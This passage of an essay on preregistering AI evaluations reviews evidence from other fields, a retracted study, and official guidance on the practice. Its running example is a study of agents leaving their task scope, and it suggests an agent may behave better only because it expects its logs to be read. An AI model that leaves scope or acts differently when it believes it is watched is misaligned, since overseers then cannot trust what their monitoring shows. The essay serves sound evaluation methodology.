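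With the plan and the report side by side, the reader might find:

| Item | Protocol | Report | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypothesis | The notice lowers the share of runs that leave scope | The same | Nothing |
| Secondary outcome | Share of jobs completed | Not mentioned | Calculates it from the logs |
| Valid runs | 294 per arm | 296 without the notice, 281 with it | Looks for the missing runs |
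| Types of task | No analysis planned | "Strongest effect on file-editing tasks" | Treats the finding as exploratory |

The missing runs could decide whether the result is significant. The team launched 300 runs in each arm. According to the logs, four without the notice and six with it never reached the model, which leaves 296 and 294 valid runs. The report therefore omits 13 valid runs from the notice arm, about 2% of the batch. If eight of those 13 left scope, the p-value rises above 0.05, and if all 13 did, it is 0.15.

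Whole batches can go missing too, so the reader also needs a list of every batch the team started. Under a strict rule in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI research agents, every confirmatory audit that starts uses up part of an error budget set in advance, even if nobody finishes it. An evaluator who splits a 5% budget equally over five audits tests each at 1%. If she abandons four of them, she still has to test the remaining one at 1%.

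Undisclosed pilots leave fewer traces. The history of a public repository may contain outputs older than the protocol, or code for models that the report never names. A file called "prompt_v7" suggests six earlier versions. A prediction that matches the result very closely can also be a sign. With 294 runs per arm, even a team that knew the true gap exactly would get a result within 0.1 percentage points of it only about 2% of the time. None of this proves that a pilot took place, since a prediction can match by chance and people number files carelessly, but it gives the reader something specific to ask the researchers.

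Few readers will do all of this for every study. Comparing the primary outcome and number of runs in the preregistration with those in the paper takes a few minutes and no code, and it would have exposed the problem here.

### Whether the plan ruled anything out

A vague plan is easy to follow because it allows almost any analysis. To test for vagueness, a reader can try to reproduce the main result using only the protocol and the logs, not the team's analysis script. Each time the protocol leaves a choice between two reasonable options, the number of possible analyses doubles, so three such choices leave eight. If all eight give much the same answer, the vagueness did little harm. If only one is significant and the team reported that one, the plan offered almost no protection against selective reporting.

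*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a preprint on the damage AI agents do while working, includes a preregistration log that shows how the plan became more specific. After a review of the first version, the researchers settled five choices it had left open. For example, they set a minimum number of cases for calculating one of the rates and added a safeguard against a criterion passing vacuously. They designed the study on four models and chose three others for the confirmatory test before querying any of those three. They also named a replacement in case one was unusable. They decided beforehand to label results from frontier models exploratory and kept them out of the confirmatory totals. A git tag marks the frozen version, but it is weaker evidence of the date than an outside timestamp.

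The form that researchers fill in also seems to matter. In 2020 Bakker and colleagues compared about a hundred OSF plans and found that those on a detailed form left fewer choices open than those on a free-form one, although both kinds left some open. Staff had also reviewed the detailed plans before accepting them, so that review may explain part of the difference.

### What happened when other fields registered their studies

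In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Researchers had registered the 25 later trials in advance, and only two of those (8%) found such a benefit.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop that large, but registration isn't the only other possible cause. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. For instance, routine care for heart disease had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared a treatment with another active treatment instead of a placebo, and found that they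 didn't.

In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Among the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had had 80% power, only about 80% of the ordinary papers should have reported support. Negative results must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have turned them into positive ones.

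The comparison is less informative about how much the format itself affects the share of positive results. More than half of the registered reports were replications, whose authors may have doubted the original finding. Among the rest, half supported their first hypothesis. Researchers may also choose registered reports for risky ideas, because the journal will publish a null result. And the format combines a fixed plan with early peer review and guaranteed publication, any of which could lower the share.

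Ordinary preregistration, without the guarantee, seems to help less. In 2024 van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis. Earlier comparisons had found smaller effects in preregistered work, so the evidence on effect size conflicts, and an evaluator shouldn't count on that benefit.

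A study of economics experiments suggests one reason for the mixed results. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading journals and looked for the bunching just past the significance threshold that p-hacking produces. Registered trials showed about as much bunching as unregistered ones, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed less. A registry entry in economics can be little more than a title, an outcome and a sample size, which leaves most of the analysis open.

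None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preregistration. Researchers who volunteer to preregister may already be more careful, better funded or more worried about critics than those who don't. Comparisons over time avoid that problem, but they also pick up the effects of every other reform of the period. Only a study that randomly assigns researchers to preregister could separate the effect of preregistering from the effect of who chooses to do it.

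A randomized trial of preregistration would be fairly easy to run on AI evaluations. The organizers could take real logs from an agent and shuffle the labels of the two arms to remove any true difference. They would give the logs to many teams, require a random half to file an analysis plan first, and count how many teams in each half reported an effect. If the requirement reduced the false positive rate from 30% to 10%, 62 teams in each half would give 80% power to detect the reduction. Liu's experiment with AI analysts is close to this design, but it tested an instruction about drawing conclusions, not a requirement to file a plan.

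### A retracted study of preregistration

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to provide strong evidence for these practices. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects in social and behavioural science and then tried to replicate their own findings and one another's. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, and the effects averaged 97% of their original size. Protzko and colleagues credited practices that included large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

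Even taken at face value, the study couldn't show that preregistration was responsible, because all four laboratories used the whole set of practices and no comparison group worked without them.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer found a more serious problem when they compared the paper with the project's public records. Protzko and colleagues had written that they preregistered all their analyses. The records contained plans for the individual experiments, but none for the analysis behind the headline claim. The records also indicated that the project was originally designed to answer a different question, whether effects shrink when researchers test them repeatedly.

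The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors concluded that the researchers had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other concerns.

The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that preregistration works, but it isn't evidence that preregistration fails, and the individual experiments still took place. It also shows that the label "preregistered" guarantees little, even when a paper has passed peer review and comes from researchers who know the practice well. The critics found the problem by doing the most basic of the reader's checks, looking for a plan that covered the main claim.

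### How often researchers follow their plans

Undisclosed deviations from preregistered plans are common outside AI. In 2021 Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis, which are also the easiest ways to skew an evaluation's result.

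Hypotheses also change between preregistration and publication. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 psychology preregistrations with the resulting papers. About half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, and more than half added one. They did not find enough evidence that added hypotheses were more likely to be significant, so some of these changes may reflect carelessness or reviewers' requests rather than a search for significant results.

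Medical trials do little better, despite legal requirements and a long history of registration. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, and they wrote to the journals about all 58.

These studies give readers good reason to check, but they don't show that registration is useless. Claesen and the others could find the discrepancies only because the plans were public. Without a public plan, nobody outside the project could tell whether an outcome had been dropped.

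### Six machine-learning researchers and a survey

Machine learning has much less evidence of this kind. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023) watched six PhD students use a preregistration form while building a model. The students had 90 minutes to predict depression among American high-school students from survey data. They could choose the outcome from 12 survey questions and the predictors from 24.

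The form has two parts because model builders need to experiment before they commit to a final model for testing. Before training, researchers record the outcome, the data, any transformations and the measure of success. They can then try as many models as they like on the training data. Before using the test data, they record the final model and any changes to their earlier answers.

The choices in the first part can matter more than the model. Hofman and colleagues describe earlier work on predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be close to 100% accurate, largely because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both and published only the first would make sharing seem much more predictable than the second result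 suggests.

Several students had trouble committing to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others left open how they would fill in missing answers. The researchers had to remind several students to settle such choices. One student registered a method for missing answers and later decided that another was better, but kept to the registered one. Five of the six saw benefits in the form, and several said it made them think harder about the problem.

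The most useful result came from asking the students what they would do if the test score were disappointing. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described adjusting the model and retesting it on the same data, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported every attempt. These three had just used a form designed to prevent such retesting, and two of them saw benefits in it.

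This is early evidence about usability. The study had no comparison group, the students volunteered, and the researchers were present to correct them. Hofman and colleagues believe some students might have produced biased scores without the form, which is plausible but untested. Evaluators can still learn from the study that filling in a form doesn't teach people why they may use the test data only once.

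AI researchers have also tried registered reports on a small scale. Gundersen found none in AI journals, but the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that reviewed and accepted papers before the experiments were run. More recently, Thomas and colleagues tested their next-model proposal, but the results were too noisy to show that the method prevents p-hacking.

### Plans written after the exploring is done

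One of the six students pointed out that a motivated researcher could register a plan and then depart from it without anyone noticing. A researcher could also explore first and register afterwards, which is especially easy when runs take little compute. No registry can rule out either practice, so a reader who treats registration as proof of honesty will sometimes be wrong.

An evaluator who controls every part of the study can make such cheating harder but can't prevent it. Giving up control of the test makes it much harder. In machine-learning competitions, an organizer publishes training data and keeps the test answers secret, so entrants can explore freely but can't tune their models to the answers directly. An evaluation team could likewise have an outside group write the final tasks and run them once, after the team has filed its plan. The outside group has to limit attempts, because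 a team that sees repeated scores can gradually learn which changes suit the hidden tasks.

A plan also restrains honest evaluators, such as the student who kept to the registered method despite having come to prefer another.

### Whether theory matters more

Another objection is that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that it does little for a field with weak theories, because registering a vague prediction doesn't improve the idea behind it. Hofman and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a researcher can register a measure that has little to do with success in practice, or a test set unlike the cases the model will be used on.

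The logging study is open to this criticism. If the notice works, the agent may be behaving better because it expects someone to read the logs, or because any additional sentence about the system makes it more cautious. The registered comparison can't distinguish these explanations. A better experiment would come from a better theory, not from more care over hashes and sample sizes. For example, the study could add an arm in which the notice states that nobody reads the logs. If the agent behaves equally well there, the first explanation becomes less likely.

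Defenders of preregistration, including Lakens, reply that a good theory still needs a severe test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a claim as false, had the claim been false. Severity therefore depends on what the researchers would have done with other data, which readers can't see in the results. If the notice does nothing, a single planned test is unlikely to show a significant drop, but a search through 20 versions may well find one. Readers need a record of the plan to know which of these the researchers did.

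The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Preregistration can show that a test was severe, and theory makes the claim worth testing. An evaluator with little idea of why an agent misbehaves would often learn more from reading transcripts and running small experiments than from a registered trial, but she shouldn't register that work as confirmatory. One of the students worried that the form would have blocked his earlier research on transformers, the design behind most language models, until he realized that the research was exploratory and didn't need it.

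### Who recommends it

Official bodies have begun to recommend preregistration, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the most detailed account of an official body's own practice. The institute's staff write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work on a new model. The plan includes the methods, the scoring and the headline statements they expect to make. They do this partly to save time, because testers may have only days before a company releases the model.

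The plan leaves out the final prompts and settings, which staff tune after they get access. This is defensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do, since a badly chosen prompt would hide its abilities. The AI Security Institute also keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from those it uses for testing. But the account mentions no public registry or outside timestamp. A plan approved only internally can constrain the staff, but it gives outside readers nothing to compare with the published results.

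*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the same definition. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. The guide describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, but only in the glossary, and none of the steps in the main text includes filing a plan. It mainly covers automated tests of capability and leaves out studies of agents and of how models tend to behave. The logging study is both, so it falls outside the guide's scope.

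The main text does include a rule that serves part of the same purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, to record every setting they try, and not to look at the second set during tuning. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test. On a benchmark of 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150, and the 95% interval around a score of 50% widens from about ±4 points to between ±8 and ±10. An evaluator with a small benchmark should calculate the statistical power of the final test before adopting this split.

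In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend preregistration more clearly. They propose that independent auditors check the safety claims of leading AI companies, and suggest that these auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing results. They write that this ensures genuinely confirmatory conclusions. That claim is too strong, because researchers often depart from their plans. They also want auditors to be free to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. Auditors can preregister and keep this freedom if they complete the registered tests as planned and label everything added later as exploratory. Since Brundage and colleagues expect the public to see only summaries of many audits, someone with access to the full report would have to check it against the plan.

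The American government's position is less explicit. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments by 31 March on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that the international guide builds on. The announcement lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as goals but doesn't mention preregistration. NIST did ask which important practices were missing from the draft.

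These documents are guidance, descriptions of practice and proposals, so an evaluator who ignores them faces no penalty. A funder or client could change that by requiring evaluators, by contract, to follow a protocol such as the one by Carro and colleagues and to publish the plan and any deviations with the results.

### A field filled in for none of 635 benchmarks

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 635 benchmark records had a link to a preregistration, the most discouraging figure on adoption. The records come from a public tool, built for the paper, that gathers AI evaluation results from leaderboards, papers and other sources and shows what information is missing. Each record has a field for a preregistration link.

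The 0.0% figure shows that this collection has no links to preregistered plans. It doesn't measure how often evaluators preregister, and many examples from 2026 show that some do. The tool fills most fields automatically from existing databases, so it can't retrieve preregistrations from databases that have no place to record them. The only other field that Reuel and colleagues single out at 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still in use, and it depends entirely on developers volunteering the information. They also write that they leave commitments made before a run to separate registries. In addition, evaluators preregister studies rather than benchmarks. Thousands of teams may use the same benchmark, and one team's plan would not necessarily appear in the benchmark's record.

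Other gaps in the collection would hinder even a reader who had found a plan. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. If the protocol specifies a temperature of zero and the report gives none, the reader can't tell whether the evaluators followed it. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so the reader usually couldn't compare the score with someone else's.

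A better way to measure adoption would be to draw a random sample of recent evaluation papers, search each for a registration, and record whether its date precedes the first run and whether the main result matches the plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues did the first part of this for language research and found four papers that mentioned preregistration. Reuel and colleagues evidently find a plan useful in their own work, since they preregistered the literature review on which they based the tool.
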